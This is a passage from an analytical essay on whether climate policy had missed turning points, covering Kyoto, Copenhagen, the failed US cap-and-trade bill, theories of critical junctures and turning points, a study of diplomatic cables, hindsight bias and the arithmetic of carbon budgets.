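Rayner and Gwyn Prins, of the London School of Economics, thought governments should never have taken the Kyoto route. Most others who call Kyoto a lost chance think the protocol was too weak or that too few countries joined. Prins and Rayner made their case in *Time to ditch Kyoto* (2007), a commentary in *Nature*, and in a longer essay that year, *The Wrong Trousers*. They called the protocol "doomed from the beginning" and judged that it had wasted fifteen years, which dates the mistake to about the time of Rio.

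Prins and Rayner argued that Kyoto's negotiators had copied the wrong models. Treaties on ozone, sulphur pollution and nuclear weapons dealt with problems that were complicated but had a definable end. They called such problems "tame", and called climate change "wicked" because it arises from the whole way economies develop and use energy, a system nobody fully understands and no single agreement can redirect. Kyoto also relied on governments to create a market in emission permits from the top down, which Prins and Rayner argued no one had done successfully on a global scale for any commodity.

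Prins and Rayner pointed to emissions cuts that Kyoto had not caused. Russia, Ukraine and Germany had secured a baseline from before the collapse of communist industry, so they could claim credit for factories that were closing anyway. Most of Britain's reductions came from Margaret Thatcher's fight with the coal unions and the arrival of North Sea gas. Prins and Rayner concluded that America's absence could not explain Kyoto's failure, because the treaty was also failing in Europe and Japan, which had embraced it.

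This comparison is useful but imperfect. If the United States had joined, it would probably have bought many permits, using up much of the surplus from the former communist countries and raising the price for everyone else. Prins and Rayner also declared the protocol a failure in 2007, a year before its targets began to apply. Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues report in *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (2021) that countries fully complied with their legal commitments under the protocol. The disagreement is partly about how much compliance matters, since a country could comply by buying credits or because it had lost its heavy industry. Stoddard and colleagues agree that the commitments never matched the scale of the problem.

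Prins and Rayner wanted governments to give up on a universal treaty, let trading schemes grow from below, and spend much more on energy research and on adapting to a warmer climate. They called this silver buckshot, as opposed to a silver bullet, and suggested that under it, investment in energy on a wartime scale "might have already begun". Kyoto did not forbid governments to spend money on research, but Prins and Rayner argued that it had acted as a sedative by persuading the public that somebody was dealing with the problem. A British opinion poll they cite suggests a simpler difficulty. It found that 85% of people believed the world was warming, but 65% opposed a rise in fuel duty and only a quarter were prepared to fly less, and they may have been reluctant even without Kyoto.

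Prins and Rayner rejected the idea that one agreement could solve the problem, but even they thought a single meeting could decide the direction of climate policy. They saw a "slender window of opportunity" before governments met in Bali in December 2007 to settle the next phase. The governments agreed there to two more years of negotiation, ending at Copenhagen.

### Copenhagen, 2009

Politicians stressed the importance of the Copenhagen summit before it took place. In February 2009 the European Union's environment commissioner, Stavros Dimas, called it the world's last chance to stop climate change before the point of no return. In October the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, warned that there was no plan B. People therefore thought the meeting mattered at the time, not only in hindsight. But Dimas and Brown also wanted to press other governments into a deal, which gave them a strong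 reason to say that there would be no second chance.

The binding treaty they wanted was out of reach before the summit began. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Singapore in November, the Danish prime minister, who was to host the summit, proposed settling for a political agreement, and President Obama supported him. Obama had little to offer because Congress had not finished work on a climate bill. He pledged to cut US emissions by about 17% from 2005 levels by 2020, in line with what the House had passed, and made even that depend on legislation. China did not want an international treaty to limit its emissions.

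On the last night, Obama settled a three-page accord with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. It recognised the goal of keeping warming below 2°C, invited countries to submit pledges of their own choosing, and set a goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance for poorer countries by 2020. Several governments objected, and the full conference only "took note" of it.

People disagreed about who had wasted the chance. Ed Miliband, the British climate secretary, blamed China for vetoing long-term targets. The Sudanese diplomat who spoke for the bloc of developing countries called the accord a suicide pact for Africa, imposed to protect rich economies. The documentary that Al Jazeera describes blames closed talks among major powers that shut out developing countries. That fits the experience of the many small and poor countries that were not in the room, but four of the five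 governments in the final negotiation counted as developing countries under the convention.

Whether Copenhagen was a lost chance depends on how much one expected from a binding treaty. Stoddard and colleagues include it, with Kyoto's entry into force and the Paris Agreement, among events that triggered an expansion of national climate laws. Governments also built the 2015 Paris Agreement on Copenhagen's idea of voluntary pledges. People who thought only binding targets would work saw the accord as confirming their defeat, but someone who shared Prins and Rayner's view of treaties would regret the outcome less.

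### The American cap-and-trade bill, 2009–2010

The bill that Obama was waiting for would have set a falling limit, or cap, on most American emissions. Companies would have needed a permit for each tonne and could have traded permits with one another. *Naming the Problem*, by the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), is the fullest account of the bill's failure. It follows the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of large companies and environmental organisations that worked out a plan and published it in January 2009. The coalition expected to win votes from both parties because both presidential candidates in 2008 had supported the general approach.

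The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against. If those eight Republicans had voted against it, it would have lost by 211 to 220. In the Senate it needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a bill. One compromise after another collapsed, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up. No Republican senator supported the final attempts.

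Skocpol rejects the two explanations she heard most often from environmentalists in Washington. Some said the recession had made the climate bill impossible, and others said it could have passed if Obama had put it ahead of health reform. She points out that health reform went through the same Congress during the same recession and became law in March 2010. Obama had begun rounding up votes for the climate bill months before he did so for health reform, and health reformers complained to her that he was too passive in almost the same words as environmentalists did.

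The comparison with health reform is good evidence that the recession alone did not defeat the climate bill, but weaker evidence about what would have saved it. Skocpol credits much of health reform's success to a network of unions and local groups that could put pressure on Congress from outside Washington, which the climate campaign lacked. But the health bill could pass the Senate without Republican votes, and did so on Christmas Eve 2009 with the support of 58 Democrats and two independents. The climate bill could not, because some Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to oppose it. Local organising might have changed a few of their minds, but it would have had to persuade senators whose constituents mined coal.

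Skocpol's own explanation is the radicalisation of the Republican Party, and she places the "critical juncture" earlier, in 2007. The term means a short period when choices are unusually open and have lasting effects. In February of that year the IPCC published an alarming report and Al Gore's film about warming won two Oscars. Fox News carried one straightforward story about the report, but the same evening it began to present climate science as a political hoax, and it kept doing so. Its stories about climate change rose from 39 in 2006 to 190 in 2007. Over the same period, opinion polls showed a sharp rise in doubt about warming, mainly among Republicans. When the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, appeared in 2009, it could threaten Republican politicians who compromised with defeat by their own voters.

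The timing fits, although Skocpol acknowledges that researchers find it hard to tell whether a channel shapes its viewers' opinions or follows them. A larger problem is that, on her account, television executives were the ones with a decisive choice in 2007, and she does not identify anything the reformers could have done that year to stop them. She is also inconsistent about what the reformers could have known. Early in the report she writes that nothing about their strategy looked irrational when Obama took office, but later she asks how they missed signs that were "plain to see" in the voting records that environmental groups themselves published every year.

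Skocpol is more restrained about her preferred policy. In December 2009, Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins introduced a 39-page bill that would have sold permits and returned most of the money to the public, about $1,100 a year for a family of four. Skocpol thinks a future campaign could win popular support for something like it, but she does not call it a missed opportunity, because it had no movement behind it in 2009 and 2010.

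McKibben objected to Skocpol's report for a different reason. He argued in Grist that if the cuts have to be deep and quick, a bill that can get through Congress is "at best half the battle". To him, the important fact about the bill was that it came late. Skocpol considered the bill's failure "a watershed not an interruption", and later events support her, at least about the cap. The large climate law that Congress passed in 2022 relied mainly on subsidies, and Democrats passed it alone.

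### The obstacle and the date

Skocpol noticed that after the defeat each group tended to blame somebody else and to conclude that the approach it had always favoured was right. Dan Lashof of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a core member of the coalition, blamed Republican obstruction and Obama's decision to put health reform first, and thought the coalition should have bargained with more companies. Groups further to the left had always distrusted deals with polluters, and some decided that the real opportunity had come in April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded and an angry public might have turned on the oil industry. Supporters of clean energy investment were fairly cheerful, because they had never thought the bill would achieve much.

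These people were looking at the same bill over the same eighteen months, but they disagreed about when the chance was lost because they differed on what had stood in the way. The wider list of lost chances follows a similar pattern.

| Account | Main obstacle | When the chance was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nathaniel Rich | Human reluctance to give up present comfort | Noordwijk, 1989 |
| *The White House Effect*, as the Redford Center describes it | Deliberate obstruction under one president | 1988–1992 |
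| Prins and Rayner | Reliance on a universal treaty with targets | From Rio to Kyoto, 1992–1997 |
| The documentary described by Al Jazeera | The oil lobby | The Senate vote of 1997, among others |
| Skocpol | A radicalised Republican Party | 2007 |
| Dan Lashof | Republican obstruction and weak presidential leadership | 2009–2010 |
| Left-leaning environmental groups | Bargaining with polluting companies | The oil spill of April 2010 |

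A writer could study a moment first and discover the obstacle there, but sometimes the theory clearly came earlier. Rayner had published advice on a different kind of climate policy in 1998, and Skocpol had recently co-written a book on the Tea Party. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* suggests that this may be why she understood the failure when others did not. Specialists do see things that other people miss, but if someone's theory already determines which year matters, choosing that year adds no evidence for the theory.

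Comparisons are more informative because they can contradict the argument they are meant to support. Health reform could have failed along with the climate bill, and Europe could have cut its emissions sharply under Kyoto. The energy tax is informative in another way, because a Democrat stopped it in committee while his own party controlled Congress and the White House. Its failure is hard to explain by blaming Republicans, presidential weakness or the design of treaties, which may be why so few people name it as their lost chance.

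### Thirty years without a decisive moment

Stoddard and colleagues explain the failure without attributing it to a single moment. They ask why global emissions kept rising after 1990 despite a climate convention, two major agreements under it and hundreds of formal decisions. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement were about 60% higher in 2018 than in 1990. The only notable interruptions they find in the rise came with the financial crisis and the pandemic rather than with a treaty.

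The review has 23 authors. Isak Stoddard and Kevin Anderson chose nine subjects and invited a pair of specialists to review the research on each. They picked the pairs partly for their different approaches, and gave priority to people able to criticise orthodox thinking. They then sorted the nine subjects into three groups:

- International climate governance, the fossil fuel industry, and geopolitics and military power. They call this the Davos cluster, after the Swiss resort where political and business leaders meet.
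- Economics, the computer models that governments use to plan emission cuts, and energy supply. This is the Enabler cluster, because experts in these fields tend to make existing arrangements look reasonable.
- Inequality, high-carbon lifestyles, and the ways in which people imagine the future. The name here is the Ostrich and Phoenix cluster, since people may either ignore the problem or begin to live differently.

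Many of the explanations concern processes that no conference could have stopped. Cities developed around the car, and people's daily routines adapted to them. Planners relied on models in which future technology removes carbon dioxide from the air on a vast scale, which made slow emissions cuts look acceptable. The richest tenth of the world's people may have caused as much as half of all emissions since 1990, and they are best able to protect themselves from the effects. Stoddard and colleagues accept some criticisms of how the negotiations were designed, such as the need for consensus, but they give more weight to deliberate obstruction, unequal power and a lack of leadership from rich countries, above all the United States. They argue that even under Democratic presidents, American negotiators worked to remove the distinction between the obligations of rich and poor countries.

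Stoddard and colleagues find that the common factor is power. They use the word broadly, to cover the influence of governments and companies, the authority of experts who define which policies are realistic, and the hold of ideas such as the belief that progress means economic growth. This breadth makes the conclusion hard to test, because almost any failure to change a society can count as a result of power in one of these senses. They acknowledge that each attempt to group the subjects suggested different common threads, and that a focus on power may seem to add little to other analyses.

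Their method also favours the kind of answer they reached, because studying nine subjects that each span the whole thirty years tends to produce explanations that span the whole period too. A review organised around the votes of 1993, 1997 and 2009 would probably have made individual decisions look more important. The emissions curve can't show how much those decisions mattered, because it reflects only the ones that governments actually took. We would expect emissions to rise steadily under weak agreements whether or not a strong one would have made a difference.

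Stoddard and colleagues write that decisive action around the end of the 1980s, through moderate emissions cuts and a gradual move away from fossil fuels, could have averted much of the warming that is now unavoidable. Their account of power explains why nobody took that action. It is compatible with Rich's view that such action was possible, but not with his view that only human nature stood in the way. Stoddard and colleagues end by identifying a turning point of their own, writing in 2021 that "a critical tipping point has emerged" and that societies must either change radically or have the climate force change on them. Prins and Rayner had seen a similar opening at Bali fourteen years earlier.

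## What makes a moment a turning point, and whether it can be recognized as it happens

Skocpol called 2007 a critical juncture in American climate politics, Prins and Rayner saw a window of opportunity before the Bali talks that year, and Rich described a chance that governments missed at Noordwijk. Writers on climate use these terms more or less interchangeably, but political scientists and sociologists distinguish between a policy window, a critical juncture and a turning point, and a moment can easily be one without being another. The terms also differ in how much of what they describe people could observe at the time.

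### Three definitions

The American political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of a policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. To explain why officials suddenly pay attention to a subject they have ignored for years, he described three things that develop largely independently. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, often long before anyone asks for them, and the political mood shifts with elections and public opinion. A policy window is the limited period in which the three coincide, making a decision possible. Some windows open on a schedule, for instance when a law comes up for renewal, and others open after a disaster or a change of government. They tend to close quickly, because attention moves on or the officials in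 charge leave.

A policy window means only that a decision is possible. It can open for a trivial measure, and a government can use it without lasting effect.

The phrase "critical juncture" comes from historical institutionalism, a school of political science that studies why institutions such as parties, laws and treaties last. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen complained that scholars used the phrase casually, and defined it exactly as a relatively short period in which there is a "substantially heightened probability" that people's choices will affect some outcome.

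Under this definition, the period must be short relative to the process it starts, so a decade can be a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one the following year. The probability that choices matter must also be higher during the period than before or after it. It drops afterwards because of path dependence, meaning that once people have built on one option, it becomes harder to go back to the others.

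The definition makes sense only for a named outcome, and usually for a named institution. A year that is critical for a country's party system may leave its form of government unchanged. Capoccia and Kelemen also think the idea rarely fits outcomes with slow, cumulative causes. Such a cause may finally pass a threshold and bring about rapid change, which is a tipping point. But the outcome was becoming steadily more likely before then, so there was no short period in which choices mattered unusually much. Warming builds up this way, so it would be a mistake to look for a critical juncture in the temperature record, though there may be one in the history of climate treaties or laws.

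Under this definition, a moment can be a turning point even if nothing changes. Most scholars find junctures by starting from a change and tracing it back to its origin, and Capoccia and Kelemen object that this leaves out the near misses. If leaders have several workable options and seriously consider a change before rejecting it, their choice matters as much as if they had accepted it, even though it restores the old arrangement. Capoccia's study of Europe between the world wars covers both democracies that collapsed and others that came close but survived. If he had looked only at the collapses, he would have had much less basis to say which decisions made the difference, since leaders in the surviving countries might have made the same decisions.

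In *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures*, Soifer (2010) distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the usual constraints, from productive conditions, which then send countries in different directions. A near miss has the permissive conditions without enough of the productive ones. Soifer might not call it a critical juncture, however, because he treats the divergence as part of what makes a juncture critical. Capoccia's definition in *Critical junctures* (2016) is also stricter than the 2007 definition. It requires the decisions of important people to be "causally decisive" for the path that follows, whereas the 2007 definition required only that they be unusually likely to matter.

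In either version, powerful people usually make the important choices. Economists who study path dependence tend to focus instead on small events. Capoccia and Kelemen quote an example from the economist Brian Arthur, in which cars arrive on an island with no traffic rules. Small events, such as a dog running into the road, tip the drivers towards one side until everybody uses it. Capoccia and Kelemen answer that in Europe the choice often had little to do with drivers. Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French standard across much of the continent. A lasting outcome can arise either way, but a historian can name the people who chose it only in the French case.

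The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in the article *On the Concept of Turning Point* (1997) and later in a book, defined a turning point more strictly, as a bend between two stretches that each keep a fairly steady course. Legewie and Tucci (2019), in *Conceptualizing Turning Points in Socio-economic Trajectories*, draw on Abbott to say that nobody can identify a turning point until enough time has passed to show whether a new course has begun. Abbott's example, quoted in the blog post *turning points* (2021), is the stock market. If past and present prices were enough to identify a turn, a computer program could use them to beat the market. It can't, because a price is a peak only if lower prices follow.

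Carbon emissions present the same difficulty. During the pandemic in 2020, anyone could have taken 2019 for their peak, but it turned out to be one high point among several. Legewie and Tucci criticise Abbott's approach on similar grounds, arguing that an apparent maximum may be just one phase of a cycle. Abbott requires a steady course both before and after a turning point, which deals with many of these cases, but somebody still has to decide how long the new course must hold.

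### Noordwijk under each definition

By November 1989, two of Kingdon's three conditions were in place. Hansen's testimony and the press coverage that followed had made warming a problem that politicians felt obliged to mention, and the Toronto target and the Dutch freeze were concrete proposals. The third condition, political support, was strong in most of the delegations but missing in the White House. Whether there was a policy window depends on the decision in question. There was a window for starting treaty negotiations, and governments used it. There was also a window for a common emissions target in the Netherlands and Sweden, but not in Washington. Kingdon was describing a single national government, and it isn't obvious how to combine the policy windows of sixty governments.

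Applying Capoccia and Kelemen's definition requires naming an outcome first. If the outcome is the design of the climate treaty, the years from 1988 to 1992 are a good candidate for a critical juncture. They were short compared with the more than three decades that governments have spent negotiating under the convention. There was no earlier climate treaty to work around, and the terms that governments accepted at Rio constrained what they tried at Kyoto. Noordwijk is harder to single out within those years, because choices mattered no less after the meeting than before it. The wording of the convention was still open, and the American refusal that kept a binding target out of it came in 1992. So Noordwijk was probably part of a critical juncture but not one by itself.

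Noordwijk could still have been a near miss. The ministers considered a freeze with a common deadline and rejected it, which satisfies part of the test, but Capoccia and Kelemen also require that the change was plausible. Sununu in effect denied that it was when he said that no leader of the time was willing to make costly commitments. If he was right, Noordwijk was not a near miss.

By Abbott's definition, November 1989 was not a turning point, because global emissions were rising before it and kept rising afterwards. The same is true of the other moments on the usual list, since the complaint about all of them is that emissions stayed on course. To call one of these moments a missed turning point is to claim that it would have been a turning point if somebody had decided differently.

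### Danto's ideal chronicler

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) that much of what historians say about earlier events depends on later ones. He imagined an ideal chronicler, whom *Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) describes as having complete information about the present and the past and an unlimited ability to analyse it. Danto thought that even this chronicler could not tell how significant an event was while it was happening.

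1. Some true descriptions of an event refer to another event that comes later. "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" describes something that happened in 1618, but it also refers to the length of the war, and so to its end in 1648.
2. Nobody can know that such a description is true until the later event has happened.
3. The ideal chronicler knows everything that has happened so far, but not what will happen next.
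4. So in 1618 the chronicler could have recorded every word and blow exchanged in Prague, but could not have written that sentence.
5. When historians call an event significant, they rely largely on descriptions of this kind.
6. The chronicler's record of an event, however complete, therefore leaves out its significance.

Most of what people say about the lost decade depends on knowing what happened later. In 1979 nobody could know that Pomerance was beginning ten years of campaigning that would end at Noordwijk, and people could call the decade lost only after emissions had kept rising for years after it.

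The second premise is the easiest to attack. Astronomers can predict next year's eclipses, and a chronicler with complete information and unlimited powers of analysis might predict politics in the same way. So the argument works only if human affairs are unpredictable, at least in the details that interest historians. Risi and colleagues give a good reason to think they are, with the example of the storming of the Bastille on 14 July 1789. To foresee its significance, the chronicler would have had to predict both the French Revolution and how it would change people's ideas about sovereignty, which then influenced later revolutions. The judgement also depends on what future historians will care about, which is no easier to predict than a revolution.

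Even if we accept the whole argument, it rules out only one kind of knowledge. A delegate at Noordwijk could not have known that this was the conference where the world lost its chance, but he could have estimated the probability. He might have reasoned that governments already intended to strengthen the two-year-old Montreal Protocol, that carbon would be harder than ozone, and that there was perhaps one chance in four that a weak text now would mean a weak treaty for decades. That estimate uses only evidence available in 1989, so the ideal chronicler could have made it too. The conference happened only once, so its outcome could not show whether one in four was the right figure. But if the same delegate made a hundred such estimates, we could check whether the things he considered 25% likely happened about a quarter of the time.

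The chronicler could also record many useful facts that don't refer to the future, such as who had the authority to accept the freeze, which governments were ready to sign and when they would next meet. A policy window consists of facts like these, so people can recognize one while it is open. They can recognize only part of a critical juncture. It may be clear that leaders have an unusually wide range of options, but the definition also requires that choices matter less afterwards, which nobody can observe yet. People can recognize a turning point in Abbott's sense only afterwards. The blog post *Turning points* (2008) reaches the same conclusion and gives an example of a premature announcement. When Nguyen Van Thieu took office in South Vietnam in 1967, people proclaimed a new era, but the old policies continued and the country kept sliding towards defeat.

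### Two million diplomatic cables

Risi and colleagues tried to measure how good people's estimates are, which Danto's argument doesn't establish. They used 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, State Department historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for the *Foreign Relations of the United States*, an official series that must by law give a thorough and accurate account of foreign policy. The researchers counted a cable as historically important if it was in the series.

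They then needed a measure of how important each cable had seemed at the time. Senders had added markings to their cables, such as secret, urgent, or for the attention of the president or the secretary of state. After reading hundreds of cables, the researchers picked out 22 such markings, gave each a positive or negative weight, and added up the weights to rate each cable. Any cable rated above some cutoff counts as an alarm, meaning a prediction that historians would later choose it.

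Two things matter in judging the alarms. Precision is the share of them that turn out to be correct, and recall is the share of all the important cables that they catch. A low cutoff catches nearly everything but produces many false alarms, while a high one does the reverse. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score is 1 for perfect predictions and close to 0 if either of its parts is close to 0. The researchers used the cutoff that gave the highest score.

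The ratings scored 0.86 on a sample with equal numbers of important and unimportant cables, where marking every cable as important would have scored 0.67. Their score fell to 0.33 with 50 unimportant cables for each important one, to 0.24 with 100, and to 0.05 on the full collection, where the ratio was 1,132 to one.

The ratings did contain information. A score of 0.05 is more than twenty times the score from marking every cable in the full collection. Eight of the ten highest-rated cables concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia, so diplomats evidently recognized some of the great crises of their day. Overall, though, historians were only four percentage points more likely to select the highest-rated cables than the lowest-rated ones.

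Risi and colleagues also built an approximation of the ideal chronicler. They trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, using their full text and thousands of other features, then used it to predict which cables from 1979 the historians had chosen. The historians had chosen 168 of that year's 321,654 cables.

| Cables from 1979 | Ratings from the time | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
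| Important cables found | 17 (10%) | 27 (16%) |
| Important cables missed | 151 | 141 |
| False alarms | 753 | 173 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 17 of 770 (2.2%) | 27 of 200 (13.5%) |
| F1 score | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The cables the model flagged were about six times as likely to be important as those the ratings flagged. Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) understates this gap because it compares the model's score for 1979 with the ratings' score of 0.05 for all seven years. But the model still missed five out of six important cables. The two methods had only three correct finds in common, and together they found 41 important cables and missed 127.

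These results are poor mainly because important cables are so rare. In 1979 the ratings gave a false alarm for fewer than one in 400 of the unimportant cables, but there were 321,486 of those, so the false alarms outnumbered the correct ones by 44 to one. If important and unimportant cables had been equally common, the same error rates would have made nearly 98% of the alarms correct. Anyone watching climate negotiations has a milder version of this problem. Governments have taken hundreds of formal decisions under the convention, and if only a handful had lasting effects, even an observer with good judgement would probably pick out many that did not.

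Almost all the false alarms with the highest ratings were secret cables, and many were urgent. The top two reported on sensitive contacts with foreign leaders. Matthew Connelly, the historian on the team, told Scientific American that there is "a kind of narcissism of the present". High rank and urgency are weak evidence that a meeting will matter later. Both were present at Copenhagen, which politicians declared a last chance before it began.

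The model's worst misses were cables that looked routine. It gave one of its lowest scores to a cable about a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. The cable had an administrative label and no secrecy marking, but historians now see it as part of the history of gay rights. Here Danto seems to be right about the reason as well as the result, since the cable became significant partly because of later events and later historians' interests.

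Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", but their results could not have refuted him, because his argument concerns what anyone can know about descriptions that refer to later events. It would stand even if the model had found all 168 cables by guessing well. The study is better evidence on the practical question of how well people can guess, although that evidence has several limits.

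The study's most serious limitation is that the diplomats were not trying to predict history. They marked a cable as secret or urgent so that the right people would handle it properly, and a request to evacuate an embassy is urgent whether or not anyone will remember it. The study shows that urgency and secrecy are poor guides to later importance, but people might do better if asked directly which events would matter. The researchers also acknowledge that their weights were subjective.

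The historians' choices are an imperfect measure of importance. Emily Erikson, a sociologist who had no part in the study, told Scientific American that the selection depended on the judgement of a few historians. They were also choosing documents that help to explain American policy, and a cable can do that without recording a decision that changed anything. When several cables covered the same event, the historians had little reason to include them all. Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 covered the same subjects as its correct alarms. If we count those 83 as correct, 110 of its 200 alarms were right and its F1 score rises to 0.24.

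On the other hand, the model used some hindsight, because it learned from the historians' selections for 1973 to 1978, which they made decades later. A real observer in 1979 would not have had those selections, and so would have had even less to go on.

Making a long list of possibly important events is easier than picking out the ones that matter. According to Scientific American, the researchers could tune the model to discard 96% of the cables while keeping 80% of the important ones. For 1979, that would leave about 12,900 cables, of which roughly 134, or one in a hundred, were important. This would save an archivist a great deal of reading, but it would be less useful to a government that could fight hard at only one or two conferences.

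### Why the moment looks obvious afterwards

Important moments are hard to pick out at the time but often seem obvious later, perhaps partly because of hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, tested this bias on students in Israel, using short descriptions of events they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the information in the passage.

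Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. The probability given to a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among those who believed the Gurkhas had won, and the probabilities for both kinds of stalemate rose in the same way. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons, using six versions of the experiment and four events. In every comparison, people who thought an outcome had occurred considered it more probable than people who did not know, and the average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Few of them thought the outcome had been inevitable, with only 2.1% giving it a probability of 100%.

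Knowing the result also changed how relevant facts seemed. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. A historian who knows how Noordwijk ended may similarly find the climate model on Sununu's computer more revealing than a reporter would have in October 1989.

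Fischhoff saw that some of this might be reasonable, since learning who won a war can tell us something about the two armies, and no one can establish the true probability of a war that happened once. So in a second experiment, he gave 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated what they would have known. In a third, people overestimated what others had known when those others had not been told the outcome.

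Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate difference of 0.60 standard deviations between the groups. They also repeated an experiment from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977) with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40. But when Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil, their main tests found no difference, and pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. An online register of replications lists another failure from 2024, but its description is so similar to the Brazilian study that the two may rest on the same sample. Decent evidence supports the existence of the bias, but its size seems to vary a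 good deal, and Fischhoff's 10.8 points can't be assumed to hold for historians who have studied an event for years.

According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), people who underestimate how much they had to learn can end up with a "seemingly surprise-free past" and a future full of surprises. This is probably the greater danger for someone looking for the next turning point, because if past turning points seem to have been easy to recognize, it is natural to expect the same of the next one.

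Hindsight bias affects the argument about lost chances in climate policy in two opposite ways. Because we know that governments failed to limit emissions, we may overrate how likely that failure was, which would make Sununu's "It couldn't have happened" more convincing than it should be. We may also overrate how easily people at the time could have seen the failure coming. Skocpol's remark that the warning signs were "plain to see" may be an example. Writers who believe in a missed turning point have to resist the first error, because their case requires that success was possible. The second error makes it easier for them to blame the people who were there.

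## Would another decision have changed the outcome?

A freeze agreed at Noordwijk would have limited warming only if it had lowered emissions and the lower emissions had reduced warming. We can work out most of the link from emissions to warming using physics and arithmetic, but it is much harder to establish how a decision would have changed emissions.

### What a year of delay costs

The cost of delay is how much harder or dearer a goal becomes for each year that people put off action. Suppose the world emits E billion tonnes of carbon dioxide this year and then cuts its emissions by the same proportion, r, every year. Emissions never quite reach zero, but they add up to a finite total:

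E + E(1 − r) + E(1 − r)² + … = E/r

To stay within a carbon budget B, this total can be no larger than B. The slowest steady cut that will do is therefore

r = E/B

If the world goes on emitting E for another T years before it starts, it uses up ET of the budget, and the cut becomes

r = E/(B − ET)

With emissions of 40 Gt a year and a budget of 1,000 Gt, the formula gives these results:

| Years of delay | Budget left | Yearly cut needed |
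|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 Gt | 4% |
| 5 | 800 Gt | 5% |
| 10 | 600 Gt | 6.7% |
| 15 | 400 Gt | 10% |
| 20 | 200 Gt | 20% |
| 24 | 40 Gt | 100% |

The first five years of delay add one percentage point to the necessary yearly cut, and the five years after the fifteenth add ten. But the same rule applies throughout. If the necessary cut is r this year, another year of delay raises it to r/(1 − r), so 4% becomes 4.2% and 20% becomes 25%. The curve steepens without a sharp bend, so it wouldn't mark a conference in either the eighth or the twelfth year as a turning point.

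We can calculate a deadline for starting emissions cuts only if we assume a limit on how fast emissions can fall. Stocker (2013), in *The closing door of climate targets*, started from the near-proportional relation between total emissions and peak warming. According to Live Science's *Global Warming Action Must Happen Soon*, he assumed that nations could not afford to cut emissions by more than about 5% a year, and he offered no firm deadlines. Under such a limit, cuts must begin within B/E − 1/r years, where B is the remaining carbon budget, E is current annual emissions and r is the maximum annual rate of cuts. In the example, where B/E is 25 years, a 5% limit leaves five years, a 10% limit leaves fifteen, and a 4% limit leaves none. Two people who agree about the climate science can therefore disagree by more than a decade about when the chance was lost, because they make different economic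 assumptions.

The example is close to the real position for 2°C. Friedlingstein, O’Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Global Carbon Budget 2025*, estimate what remained at the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying below each limit, and put emissions in 2025 at 42.2 Gt. The formula turns their figures into yearly cuts:

| Limit | Budget left | Yearly cut, starting in 2026 | Yearly cut after ten more years at the 2025 level |
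|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 1,055 Gt | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| 1.7°C | 525 Gt | 8.0% | 41% |
| 1.5°C | 170 Gt | 25% | None possible; the budget lasts four years |

To keep warming below 1.5°C without overshooting, the world would have to cut emissions every year more than four times as fast as fossil emissions fell during the 2020 pandemic. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026) reports that the United Nations declared in September 2026 that the world would miss the 1.5°C target within years.

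Even returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century, after overshooting it, would require greenhouse-gas emissions to fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035, or nearly 6% a year. This is the latest UN estimate, as reported by the German news agency dpa-AFX in *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). If countries carried out everything they have planned, emissions would fall by at most 15%, or about 1.6% a year.

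These budgets are less exact than they look. For the same starting date, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) puts the 1.5°C budget at 130 Gt instead of 170 Gt, a difference of about a year's emissions. The IPCC's figure from the start of 2020 was 500 Gt, and about 100 Gt of the drop since then comes from changes in methods and scenarios rather than from emissions. The budget is also smaller for better odds of staying below 1.5°C. For an 83% chance, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) shows 30 Gt left, which the world would use up within 2026. Warming also makes ecosystems release carbon, and research by Buma and colleagues, which Harvard Kennedy School summarises, finds that this shortens the timelines by two to five years.

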